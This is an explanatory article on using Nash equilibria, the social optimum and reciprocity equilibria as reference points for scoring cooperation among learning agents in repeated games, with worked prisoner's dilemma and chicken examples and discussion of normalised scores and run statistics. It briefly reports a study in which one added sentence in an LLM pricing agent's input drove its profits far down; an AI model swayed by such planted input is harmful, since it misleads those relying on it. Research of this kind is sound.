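# Nash equilibrium, social optimum and reciprocity equilibria as reference points for measuring cooperation in repeated games

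## What are the reference points, and why are they needed?

In a repeated game, the same players play round after round, each seeing what the others did before. The game is mixed-motive if the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as with two fishing firms that both want fish in the lake next year but would each like the bigger catch now. Computer scientists let artificial agents learn to play such games, largely to find out whether agents that pursue their own reward will cooperate. To judge the result, they compare the agents' payoffs with reference points, which are payoffs calculated from the game itself. The low reference point is usually what the players would earn in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The high one is usually the social optimum, the outcome that is best for the players as a group. Some researchers add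 an equilibrium in which reciprocity keeps the players cooperating.

Suppose two trained agents average 1.6 points a round. We cannot tell from this number alone whether they cooperate. It is no evidence of cooperation if two agents with no regard for each other would also earn 1.6 in that game, but if 1.6 is the most that any pair could earn, the agents cooperate perfectly.

An agent that learns alone is easier to assess because its performance can be compared with a single optimal value, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out. Purely cooperative games are also easier to assess. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) observes that all players in these games receive a common reward, which is the only measure needed. A two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, has a single value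 that each side can secure by playing well, and the players have no joint gain to miss.

Neither shortcut works in mixed-motive games. In the work that Du and colleagues reviewed, researchers agreed on little beyond reporting the total reward of all agents. Many measured something specific to the task, such as how much waste agents cleared from a river, which can't be compared across games. The main reason to use reference points is that a result's position between two calculated payoffs can be compared across games, at least roughly.

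### A single round

The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark for agents built on large language models, use these payoffs, with A's points given first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

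This one-round game is the stage game, which the players repeat. Each player starts with 1 point, and when a player cooperates, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 2. Every entry in the table follows from these rules.

In its general form the game has four payoffs: the temptation *T* to defect against a cooperator (here 3), the reward *R* for mutual cooperation (2), the punishment *P* for mutual defection (1) and the sucker's payoff *S* for cooperating with a defector (0). The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* gives the usual conditions, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*. The second condition rules out games in which the players would do best by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns earns each player an average of 1.5 points a round, while steady cooperation earns 2.

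The table partly explains what an average of 1.6 means. Each act of cooperation adds 1 point to the pair's total, so the average per player is 1 plus the share of moves that are cooperative, and 1.6 means cooperation in 60 per cent of moves. Very different pairs could produce this average. Both agents might cooperate at random with probability 0.6, whatever the other does. Both might cooperate for the first 60 of 100 rounds and defect in the rest. Or one agent might always cooperate while the other exploits it by cooperating in only one round out of five, so that the first earns 0.4 points a round and the second earns 2.8.

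The first reference point is the Nash equilibrium of a single round (the stage game), in which neither self-interested player can earn more by switching moves alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 2 points to 3 by defecting. One-sided cooperation is not an equilibrium either, because the cooperator can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone falls from 1 to 0. It is the only one, with or without randomisation, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. If the players defect in every round, each earns the static Nash payoff of 1 point per round.

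A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's best reply earns 3 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects, so B can hold A to 1 but no lower. The static Nash payoff is also 1 in this game, but the two payoffs can differ in other games.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Going from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, since both players gain a point. The dilemma is that two players who each choose their own best action will not make this change. However, the absence of possible Pareto improvements is not enough to identify the top of the scale. When A exploits B and earns 3, no Pareto improvement is possible because every other outcome leaves A worse off, yet hardly anyone would call this outcome a success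 of cooperation.

Researchers therefore rank outcomes by welfare, a single number computed from all the players' payoffs. By default, this is the sum, which is 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 when one player exploits the other and 2 for mutual defection, so mutual cooperation is the social optimum. Du and colleagues also mention the measure associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the payoff of the worst-off player, which gives 2, 0 and 1 for the same outcomes. Mutual cooperation scores highest on both measures in this game, but in other games the two measures can favor different outcomes.

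### Many rounds

Repetition changes the problem because players can base their behaviour on what happened earlier. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With a discount factor of 0.8, a point in the next round counts as 0.8 of a point now, and a point in the round after that as 0.64. The discount factor can also be read as the probability that there will be another round. Tewolde and colleagues read it this way and set it to 0.8 in their main experiments, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Two points a round are then worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 in total, and one point a round is worth 5. Multiplying a total by 1 − 0.8 converts it back to points per round, the easiest unit for stating the reference points.

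The players do not know which round is the last. If they did, they would have no reason to cooperate in it, because there would be no later rounds for their choices to affect. Expecting this, they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A policy is a rule that chooses an action from what a player has observed so far. Game theorists usually call this a strategy. A learned policy results from training, typically by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the rule to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Nobody writes a learned policy down in advance, and it can be hard to describe even after training, which is one reason researchers begin with its payoff. Hand-written policies are easier to understand. For example, a player can always defect or always cooperate. A player using tit-for-tat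 cooperates in the first round and in every later round copies the other player's previous move. A player using grim trigger cooperates until anyone defects, and then defects for the rest of the game.

*Direct Reciprocity* describes a rule that depends only on the other player's last move with two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0), always defect is (0, 0) and always cooperate is (1, 1). The agents that cooperate at random 60 per cent of the time are (0.6, 0.6), and the two numbers are equal because these agents do not respond to what the other player does.

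Tit-for-tat became famous through computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980. It won the first tournament and then a second with 62 entries, many of them designed to beat it. Its reputation has since declined somewhat. *Direct Reciprocity* cites a study of 45,600 tournaments by Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, who found that Axelrod's rules for success do not generalise. In a five-strategy tournament that the chapter runs as an exercise, always defect comes first and tit-for-tat third. How well a strategy does depends heavily on which other strategies are playing. The next table gives the long-run average per round for the policy named on the left, so the opening moves do not affect the results.

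| | against always cooperate | against tit-for-tat | against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Grim trigger would have the same row and column as tit-for-tat. The policy "always defect" earns 3 points or 1, depending entirely on its partner. Garrido-Merchán concludes more generally that the return two agents earn when they play each other is a property of the pair and is little evidence about either agent separately.

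In the repeated game, a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player could gain by switching to any other policy. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, because cooperating with a partner who defects regardless only loses a point. Two players who always cooperate are not in equilibrium, because either could switch to defection and earn 3 a round.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter than Nash equilibrium because the policies must form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories that would never arise if everyone followed the policies. For example, two tit-for-tat players with a discount factor of 0.8 are in Nash equilibrium, but not a subgame-perfect one. If B defects once by mistake, A retaliates in the next round while B, copying A's last move, cooperates. They then swap roles every round, each alternately earning 3 and 0. From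 the round after the mistake, A would earn a discounted total of 10 points by forgiving B, compared with about 8.3 by retaliating, so A would rather not carry out the threat that tit-for-tat relies on. Grim trigger avoids this problem because once anyone has defected, both players expect permanent defection, and the best reply to that is to defect.

### Where the three references lie

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the low reference point is constant defection, which earns each player 1 point a round, and the high one is mutual cooperation, which earns each player 2. The agents earn 1.6, somewhat closer to the high reference point.

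The remaining reference point is a reciprocity equilibrium, which here means an equilibrium in which players answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with retaliation. If the game is likely enough to continue, policies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger sustain a payoff of 2 points a round in equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues give a general version of this claim, one of the results known as folk theorems. If some combination of actions leaves every player better off than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, then its payoffs can be achieved in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game when the probability of continuing is high enough.

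In this game, the reciprocity equilibrium and the social optimum have the same payoff. But the social optimum is the highest total payoff the game allows, while a reciprocity equilibrium is what self-interested players could sustain. Two agents that always cooperate each earn 2 points a round, and so do two agents that play tit-for-tat. An observer could not tell the pairs apart from their payoffs or even their moves. Yet a defector would earn 3 points a round against an agent from the first pair and, after the opening round, only 1 against an agent from the second.

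Tewolde and colleagues note that unconditional defection by everyone is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium when the game is repeated. The same game therefore has some equilibria worth 1 and others worth 2, so, as Garrido-Merchán stresses, knowing that two agents "converged to an equilibrium" tells us almost nothing about cooperation.

Despite their names, the low and high references do not limit what a policy can earn. They are conventions, chosen for their meaning in the theory. An agent that always cooperates with a constant defector earns 0 a round, which is below both the low reference and the minmax payoff it could have guaranteed itself by defecting. Tit-for-tat also falls slightly short of the low reference against a constant defector if early rounds count, because it earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, a discounted average of 0.8 a round at a discount factor of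 0.8. A defector who meets an unconditional cooperator earns 3 a round, well above the social optimum.

The pair's average payoff, however, must lie between 1 and 2 in this prisoner's dilemma, because the social optimum has the highest sum in the table and mutual defection has the lowest. The social optimum sets the upper limit in any game where welfare is the sum of payoffs, but a Nash equilibrium does not always set the lower limit. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and mutual defection is a crash. The crash is the worst outcome for both and is not an equilibrium, so a badly trained pair can average less than it would in any equilibrium of the stage game.

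Scores sometimes fall outside the range. Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs of four social dilemmas so that 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for universal cooperation, and had six language-model agents play one another. GPT-4o averaged −0.13 in the unmodified one-round games, where it cooperated about half the time while the newer models defected. When the players could first agree on payments to each other, Gemini 3 Flash, run without reasoning, averaged 1.14. These payments only move points between players, and universal cooperation already yields the largest total in all four games, so the excess over 1 came out of its partners' scores.

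## How is the distance between a learned policy and the references computed?

A researcher first chooses a unit of payoff and computes the references in that unit, then lets the trained agents play, decides which rounds to count, and repeats the whole training several times. The last step is to convert the average payoff into a measure of distance and estimate its uncertainty. Choices made in the earlier steps can change the result as much as the choice of formula.

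### From trained agents to an average payoff

Points per round are a convenient unit, but the observed payoff and the references must also cover the same rounds and weight them the same way. Agents usually train on discounted rewards, whereas researchers often report undiscounted ones. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), for instance, defines social welfare as the undiscounted sum of all agents' rewards. Two agents that cooperate for 60 rounds and then defect for 40 average 1.6 points a round if every round counts equally. With a discount factor of 0.8, the average is almost exactly 2 because the late defections carry almost no weight. If the agents defect for the first 40 rounds and then cooperate for 60, the discounted average is almost exactly 1.

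In the prisoner's dilemma, the references are 1 and 2 points a round under either weighting. In games where actions have lasting effects, the references depend on the weighting, so a researcher who changes it has to calculate them again. For example, two fishing firms may do best as a group by leaving the lake alone for a few seasons if all years count equally, but by emptying it now if next year's catch counts for little.

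Random exploration causes a similar mismatch. During training, agents take some actions at random to discover what those actions earn. Suppose each agent picks its move by a coin toss in one round out of ten, so that 5 per cent of its moves differ from its policy. Two agents that otherwise always cooperate then average 1.95. Two tit-for-tat players would earn 2 without the noise, but with it they average 1.5 in the long run. Each accidental defection starts a cycle of retaliation that lasts until another accident interrupts it, so they cooperate in only half of their moves. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, switched exploration off when they tested trained pricing algorithms against new rivals. The alternative is to calculate what the reference policies would earn under the same noise.

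Researchers usually measure behaviour only at the end of training, when it has mostly settled. Three papers that propose multi-agent learning methods use different windows: the last 200 policy updates in *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026), the last 5 per cent of training in *SACHI* (2026) and the last ten evaluations in *MAGIC* (2026). For the agents that cooperate for 60 rounds and then defect, the average is 1 over the last 40 rounds and 2 over the first 60.

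Eschenbaum and colleagues show how much the choice of measurement period can matter. When their algorithms kept learning with new rivals, profits over the first 1,000 rounds were above the Nash level but well below what the algorithms had earned in training. Profits recovered to a relatively high level once behaviour settled again. Both results are correct, but settling took so long that they doubt a real firm could wait for it.

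Some researchers report the best score reached at any point in training, which is riskier. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied this on a benchmark of 26 Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Published results put the algorithm CURL ahead of another, DER, but CURL's evaluation used a maximum. When they evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published results. In a mixed-motive game, a maximum could also come from a short cooperative phase that ended when one agent learned to exploit the other.

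### How many runs, and how uncertain is the average?

Training the same algorithm twice can produce different policies, because chance affects the agents' starting point and what they try. Researchers therefore repeat the training with different seeds, the numbers that start the random number generator. Suppose five runs average 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 points. The mean is 1.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.32. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error, about 0.14. A 95 per cent confidence interval based on the *t* distribution, which allows for the small number of runs, runs from about 1.2 to 2.0, which covers almost everything between slight and full cooperation.

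*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, also describes the bootstrap. A researcher draws from the observed runs with replacement thousands of times, recalculates the average each time and reports the range containing the middle 95 per cent of those averages. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for comparisons across many tasks, but found that it understates the uncertainty when there are only three runs. They also found that researchers typically do three to ten runs.

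*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, illustrates how much extra runs narrow a confidence interval. It uses 20 seeds to train every baseline method on each of eight tasks. The interval's half-width was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two of the tasks, however, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

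More rounds can't replace more training runs, because a million rounds played by one trained pair give a precise payoff for that pair but no information about the next pair the algorithm would produce. The intervals in *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark for decision-making agents, come from 25 test episodes per task and difficulty level, so they cover variation between episodes but not between training runs.

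A mean can also be unlike the result of any single run. If three runs out of five end in full cooperation and two in full defection, the mean is again 1.6. Pant and Yu (2026) found a similar split in one environment of *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a collection of mixed-motive environments. Some runs of an algorithm called MATD3 earned around 3,000 points, others earned more than 40,000, and none fell in between. A statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution. When runs split like this, the share that ends in each group is more informative than the mean.

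### Four measures of distance

Here *x* is the observed average payoff, *N* is the payoff in the chosen Nash equilibrium and *O* is the payoff at the social optimum. In the running example, *x* = 1.6, *N* = 1 and *O* = 2.

The raw difference is *x* − *N* or *x* − *O*. The agents earn 0.6 points a round more than at the Nash equilibrium and 0.4 less than at the social optimum. This measure is the easiest to interpret if points represent a real quantity, such as money or tonnes of fish, but it cannot be compared across games with different units.

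The percentage gap is the raw difference divided by the absolute value of one reference, multiplied by 100. By this measure, the agents are 60 per cent above the equilibrium and 20 per cent below the optimum. Pant and Yu use the percentage gap.

The normalised score uses both references at once:

score = (*x* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*)

The normalised score is 0 at the equilibrium, 1 at the optimum and 0.6 in the example, so the agents achieve 60 per cent of the gain available from cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues' rescaling and the collusion index that economists use for pricing algorithms are both scores of this kind. Researchers who study single agents use the same formula with other references. In Atari games, as Agarwal and colleagues note, 0 typically stands for a random agent and 1 for an average human.

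The fourth measure is the ratio of optimal to achieved welfare, *O*/*x*, which here is 2/1.6 = 1.25. It is 1 at the optimum and rises as welfare falls. Game theorists call it the price of anarchy when *x* is the welfare of the worst equilibrium.

To compare the measures, suppose each player starts every round with 11 points instead of 1, which adds 10 to every payoff. Or suppose the experimenter counts in tenths of a point, which multiplies every payoff by 10. Neither change affects which actions the agents have an incentive to choose.

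| | Original payoffs | 10 added | Multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw difference from *N*, *O*** | +0.6, −0.4 | +0.6, −0.4 | +6, −4 |
| **Percentage gap from *N*, *O*** | +60%, −20% | +5.5%, −3.3% | +60%, −20% |
| **Normalised score** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Optimal/achieved welfare** | 1.25 | 1.03 | 1.25 |

Only the normalised score stays the same in every column.

### Why the normalised score does not change

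Replace every payoff *u* by *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive and both numbers are the same for all players and outcomes. If one action had a higher expected payoff than another, it still has, so every best reply remains a best reply and the Nash equilibria are the same. The sum of payoffs also ranks outcomes as before, so the social optimum is the same outcome. The agents' moves are fixed, so all three averages change by the same rule, to *ax* + *b*, *aN* + *b* and *aO* + *b*. The new score is

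[(*ax* + *b*) − (*aN* + *b*)] / [(*aO* + *b*) − (*aN* + *b*)] = *a*(*x* − *N*) / *a*(*O* − *N*) = (*x* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*).

The constant *b* cancels in each difference, and *a* cancels in the division. A raw difference removes only *b*, while a percentage gap or welfare ratio removes only *a*.

The proof assumes that payoffs are measured per round, or as totals over games of equal length. If agents can end a game early, adding 10 points to every round makes longer games more attractive, which may change both the equilibria and the optimum.

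Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, give a practical example of the added constant. Drivers all take the same access road and then choose between two parallel roads. Counting the time on the access road adds the same amount to the cost of every outcome without changing anyone's choice. A longer access road therefore brings the ratio between equilibrium and optimal cost closer to 1, even though drivers use the two parallel roads as badly as before. A constant can also move the ratio away from 1. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) uses shifts in cost to construct games with two players and two strategies in which average performance is arbitrarily worse than the optimum. A ratio therefore needs a meaningful zero, and Shilov, He and colleagues provide one by measuring savings relative to the cost at which a traveller would stay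 at home.

Adding a separate constant to each player's payoffs also leaves the group's score unchanged, because the constants add up to the same total in every outcome. But multiplying each player's payoffs by a separate factor can change the score. In an example from *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026), tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but raises the welfare ratio from 3/2 to 13/8.

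The normalised score has the same weakness. If we triple A's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the total is 8 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 9 when A exploits B. The social optimum is now for A to exploit B, so two agents that always cooperate score (8 − 4)/(9 − 4) = 0.8 instead of 1. Any measure based on the sum of payoffs assumes that a point is worth the same to every player.

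### Denominators near zero

If the players start each round with no points, every payoff falls by 1. Mutual defection then yields 0, and the percentage gap from the equilibrium is undefined because it divides by zero. If they start with 0.01 points instead, the agents earn 0.61 against a reference of 0.01, and the gap is +6,000 per cent.

References this close to zero do occur. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* scores agents on a scale from a random policy to an expert one. In its Tag task, the random policy scores −0.57 and the expert 36.12, so an agent that matched the expert would be about 6,400 per cent above the random policy. In its Spread task, the two policies score −79.14 and −28.46, so an agent that matched the expert would be 64 per cent above the random policy. The normalised score is 1 in both cases, or 100 on the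 paper's scale.

Negative reference values can make these measures misleading. If we subtract 3 from the original payoffs, then *N* = −2, *O* = −1 and *x* = −1.4. The percentage gap divides by the absolute value of *N* because dividing the difference of 0.6 by −2 would put the agents 30 per cent below the equilibrium when they are above it. The welfare ratio becomes −1/−1.4, or about 0.71, as if the agents had done better than the optimum. The ratio makes sense only when both welfare figures are positive.

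The normalised score fails when its two references nearly coincide. If *N* = 1 and *O* = 1.05, an error of 0.1 in the observed payoff becomes an error of 2 in the score. The problem is worse if the references are estimates. *SACHI*, for example, takes them from the worst and best of the methods it compares with. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to the statistics of such fractions, explains that if the data cannot distinguish the denominator from zero, the exact confidence interval for the fraction is unbounded. According to *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007), a method that always gives finite limits can miss its stated confidence level by any amount. When cooperation can raise the payoff so little, it is better to report the raw difference with its own confidence interval.

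### Scores below 0 and above 1

A group score below 0 means that the agents together earn less than in the reference equilibrium. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) reports an extreme case with pricing agents built on language models. Profits were averaged over all firms and the last 50 of 300 rounds, in five runs. With two firms run by Gemma-9B, the normalised score was −0.15. It fell to −3.84 when Lee and Park added a sentence about a stagnating market to one firm's information. Firms in this simulation could charge less than their costs, so their profits could fall far below the equilibrium level.

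Agents can score above 0 without having learned anything. Eschenbaum and colleagues calculated that in markets with low costs, two firms choosing prices at random would earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, because almost every price they could choose was above the equilibrium price. The payoff of random play is therefore worth reporting beside the two references.

If a group score exceeds 1 by more than sampling error, the researcher missed a better outcome or calculated the reference under different conditions. In many benchmarks, however, a score of 1 only means matching a good known policy. In *Agentick*, 1 is the return of a solver written for each task, so an agent that beats the solver scores more than 1.

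An individual player's score can also exceed 1 when that player exploits its partner. In the previous section's example, the exploited agent earned 0.4 points a round and its partner earned 2.8, which gives them individual scores of −0.6 and 1.8 and a group score of 0.6. The two agents that cooperate at random 60 per cent of the time have the same group score, but each also scores 0.6 individually.

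Here the group score is the plain average of the individual scores. In general, it is a weighted average in which each player's weight is their share of the total gain from moving from the equilibrium to the optimum. This is because a player's gain over the equilibrium equals their score times their *O* − *N*, and the group score is the sum of these gains divided by the group's *O* − *N*. Eschenbaum and colleagues state that their group index is the average of the two firms' scores, which holds in their markets because both firms have the same reference profits.

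The two averages can differ widely when the stakes are unequal. If the social optimum gives A 1 point more than the equilibrium and B 9 points more, and A scores −1 while B scores 1, the plain average is 0 and the group score is 0.8. Some players have no usable score. In the game with A's payoffs tripled, for example, the social optimum leaves B worse off than mutual defection, so B's denominator is negative and B's score falls as B earns more.

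Studies should therefore report individual scores alongside group scores. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that when they paired firms with different costs, the higher group scores came mainly from the lower-cost firm. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments with agreed payments, the average score was 0.80, but individual models' scores ranged from 0.45 to 1.14.

### Averages over runs and games

If the references are fixed, averaging the normalised scores of several runs gives the same result as averaging the payoffs first and calculating one score. This is not true of the welfare ratio. If one run earns 1 point a round and another earns 2, their ratios are 2 and 1, which average 1.5, but the ratio calculated from their mean payoff is 2/1.5, or about 1.33. With positive payoffs, the mean of the ratios is never the smaller of the two, and a single very poor run can dominate it.

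Averaging over games raises the same choice even for the normalised score. Suppose agents score 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma and earn 20 points in a second game whose references are 10 and 110, which gives a score of 0.1. The mean of the two scores is 0.35. Adding up the payoffs and references of both games before normalising instead gives (21.6 − 11)/(112 − 11), or about 0.10, because the gap between the references is a hundred times larger in the second game.

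The mean of scores weights all games equally. The pooled figure gives the share of all available points that the agents obtained, which is meaningful only if a point has the same value in every game. Dividing the second game's payoffs by 100 would raise the pooled figure to 0.35 without any change in behaviour. For unrelated games, the mean of scores is usually better, provided no game has nearly equal references.

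Agarwal and colleagues warn that a few unusual tasks can dominate a mean, while a median would not change if the scores on nearly half the tasks fell to zero. They recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. The interquartile mean is sensible for comparing algorithms, but in a study of cooperation the lowest quarter may contain the runs in which cooperation collapsed.

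*SACHI* also reports an "optimality gap", the average shortfall below 1, with scores above 1 counted as zero shortfall. Applied to individual players, this measure would distinguish our two pairs. When both players score 0.6, the average shortfall is 0.4. In the other pair, the exploited agent falls short by 1.6 and its partner by nothing, so the average is 0.8.

### Payoffs and cooperation rates

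Counting how often agents cooperate gives the same answer as the group score in our prisoner's dilemma, because every cooperative move adds 1 point to the total. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the two measures can rank pairs of agents differently. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player exploits the other. Two agents that take turns exploiting each other cooperate in half of their moves, average 2.5 points and score 0.75. Two agents that cooperate together in 60 per cent of rounds and defect together in the rest score only 0.6, although they cooperate more often.

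The two measures can also diverge when agents give up some of their payoff to enforce cooperation. If fines raise cooperation in our game from 60 to 80 per cent of moves but take 0.3 points a round from each player, the average payoff falls from 1.6 to 1.5. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) examines this problem in simulated populations with rewards and punishments. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) varies how much harm a punishment does relative to the payoff given up to impose it, and likewise finds that more cooperation need not mean more welfare. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) calculates one incentive that maximises welfare and a separate one that is just large enough to bring cooperation to 90 per cent.

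Action frequencies can also be used to measure distance from equilibrium. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* calculates the distance between two players' action frequencies over 50 rounds and those of the nearest Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. According to the paper, a distance near zero means only that the frequencies resemble an equilibrium, and an opponent might still be able to exploit the order of the moves. A large distance can also mislead, because two tit-for-tat players that cooperate in every round are as far as possible from mutual defection, yet their policies can be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

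## Which Nash equilibrium should mark the low end?

The usual low reference is the static Nash payoff. Calling it just "the Nash payoff" would be ambiguous, because a repeated game usually has many Nash equilibria, and their payoffs can differ widely.

### When cooperation becomes an equilibrium

Suppose both players use grim trigger and the discount factor is *δ*. While both cooperate, each earns 2 points a round. A player who defects earns 3 in that round and 1 in every later round, because the partner never cooperates again. The discounted average is 3(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, or 3 − 2*δ*. Defecting does not pay if this is at most 2, so grim trigger sustains cooperation when

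*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

At the discount factor of 0.8 that Tewolde and colleagues use, cooperating is worth 2 points a round and defecting only 1.4.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. As in our game, defection in every round is the only equilibrium below 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 many others appear at once.

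Above the threshold, saying that two agents "earn more than the Nash equilibrium" is ambiguous. Agents that each earn 2 points a round are 1 point above one Nash equilibrium and level with another. Even the agents that average 1.6 could be in equilibrium. They might cooperate for three rounds, defect for two, and repeat this cycle, with both defecting forever if either departs from it. In the long run, each earns 1.6 points a round. Defecting is most tempting in the third cooperative round, when it gains 1 point. But with a discount factor of 0.8, the defector also loses future cooperation worth about 1.9 points, so neither agent benefits from departing from the cycle.

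### The folk theorem

When players are patient, a repeated game can have a wide range of equilibrium payoffs. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can get it on average by varying their moves over time, and individually rational if it gives each player more than their minmax payoff. According to the folk theorem, every feasible and individually rational pair is an equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

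In our prisoner's dilemma, these pairs fill a four-sided area with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). The average per player can therefore be anything from 1 to 2. The payoffs can also be unequal. If B always cooperates and A defects in every other round, A averages 2.5 and B averages 1. If A defects slightly less often, B earns slightly more than 1, and patient players can sustain the arrangement in equilibrium.

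In the basic proof, the players follow a plan that yields the chosen payoffs, and if one of them deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. A patient player will not deviate, because the gain from one round is smaller than the later loss. No equilibrium can give a player less than the minmax payoff, because the player could get at least that much by switching to a best reply.

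This proof establishes a Nash equilibrium, but the punishers may not want to carry out the threat. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2018), in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, illustrate the problem with an altered prisoner's dilemma:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, −2 |

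Two patient grim trigger players are in Nash equilibrium in this game. But if player 1 defects anyway, grim trigger requires player 2 to defect forever, which earns player 2 −2 a round, while giving in and cooperating would earn −1. Player 2's threat is not credible, so the policies are not a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, avoided the problem by using a stage-game equilibrium as the punishment, since nobody wants to deviate from it. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, describe his result as perhaps the first of the folk-theorem type. Tewolde and colleagues state Friedman's version, which covers payoffs that are higher for every player than those in a stage-game equilibrium. In the altered game, the only stage-game equilibrium is for player 1 to defect and player 2 to cooperate, with payoffs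 of 3 and −1. Player 1 would get one point less from mutual cooperation, so Friedman's result does not apply.

Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in two-player games, sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible and individually rational payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This covers mutual cooperation in the altered game, where the minmax payoffs are 0 and −1 and both players get more than that by cooperating. After a deviation, both players hold each other to low payoffs for a limited number of rounds and then return to the plan. A player who refuses to take part in the punishment is punished in turn.

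With three or more players, someone has to reward the punishers, which requires a way to help one player without helping another. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore assumed "full dimensionality", meaning that the feasible payoffs of *n* players fill an *n*-dimensional region. They also gave a three-player game in which all players always receive the same payoff and the theorem fails. Abreu and colleagues showed that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no player's payoffs can be turned into another's by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. If two players have the same interests, nobody can punish one of them for shirking without punishing the other. The condition therefore matters for experiments in which some agents share a team reward.

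The theorem also assumes that players see one another's past moves and do not know which round is the last. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work showing that the theorem can fail, even with two players, if moves are hidden and outcomes depend partly on chance. How patient players must be varies from game to game. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (1990) gives conditions under which Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria have the same payoffs above a certain discount factor, and shows how to calculate that factor.

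### Three low references in the game of chicken

The prisoner's dilemma hides much of the difficulty because its stage game has only one equilibrium. Chicken has three. Each of the two drivers can yield or drive on:

| | B yields | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drives on** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B drives on, A does better to yield and earn 1 than to crash and earn 0. If B yields, A does better to drive on and earn 4 than to yield and earn 3. The game therefore has two pure equilibria (those without randomisation). In each, one driver yields, the other drives on, and the joint payoff is 5.

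In the mixed equilibrium both drivers randomise. If B yields with probability *p*, A earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* by yielding and 4*p* by driving on. These payoffs are equal at *p* = 1/2, where each driver earns 2, for a joint payoff of 4.

Each driver's minmax payoff is 1, because the worst B can do to A is drive on, and A then yields. The two minmax payoffs add up to 2, but this total is only a floor, because if each driver tried to hold the other to 1 by driving on, they would crash and earn nothing.

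The social optimum is a joint payoff of 6, reached when both players yield. The table gives the normalised scores of two pairs of agents, one with a joint payoff of 5 and one with 4.5.

| Low reference | Joint payoff | Score of a pair earning 5 | Score of a pair earning 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure equilibrium** | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
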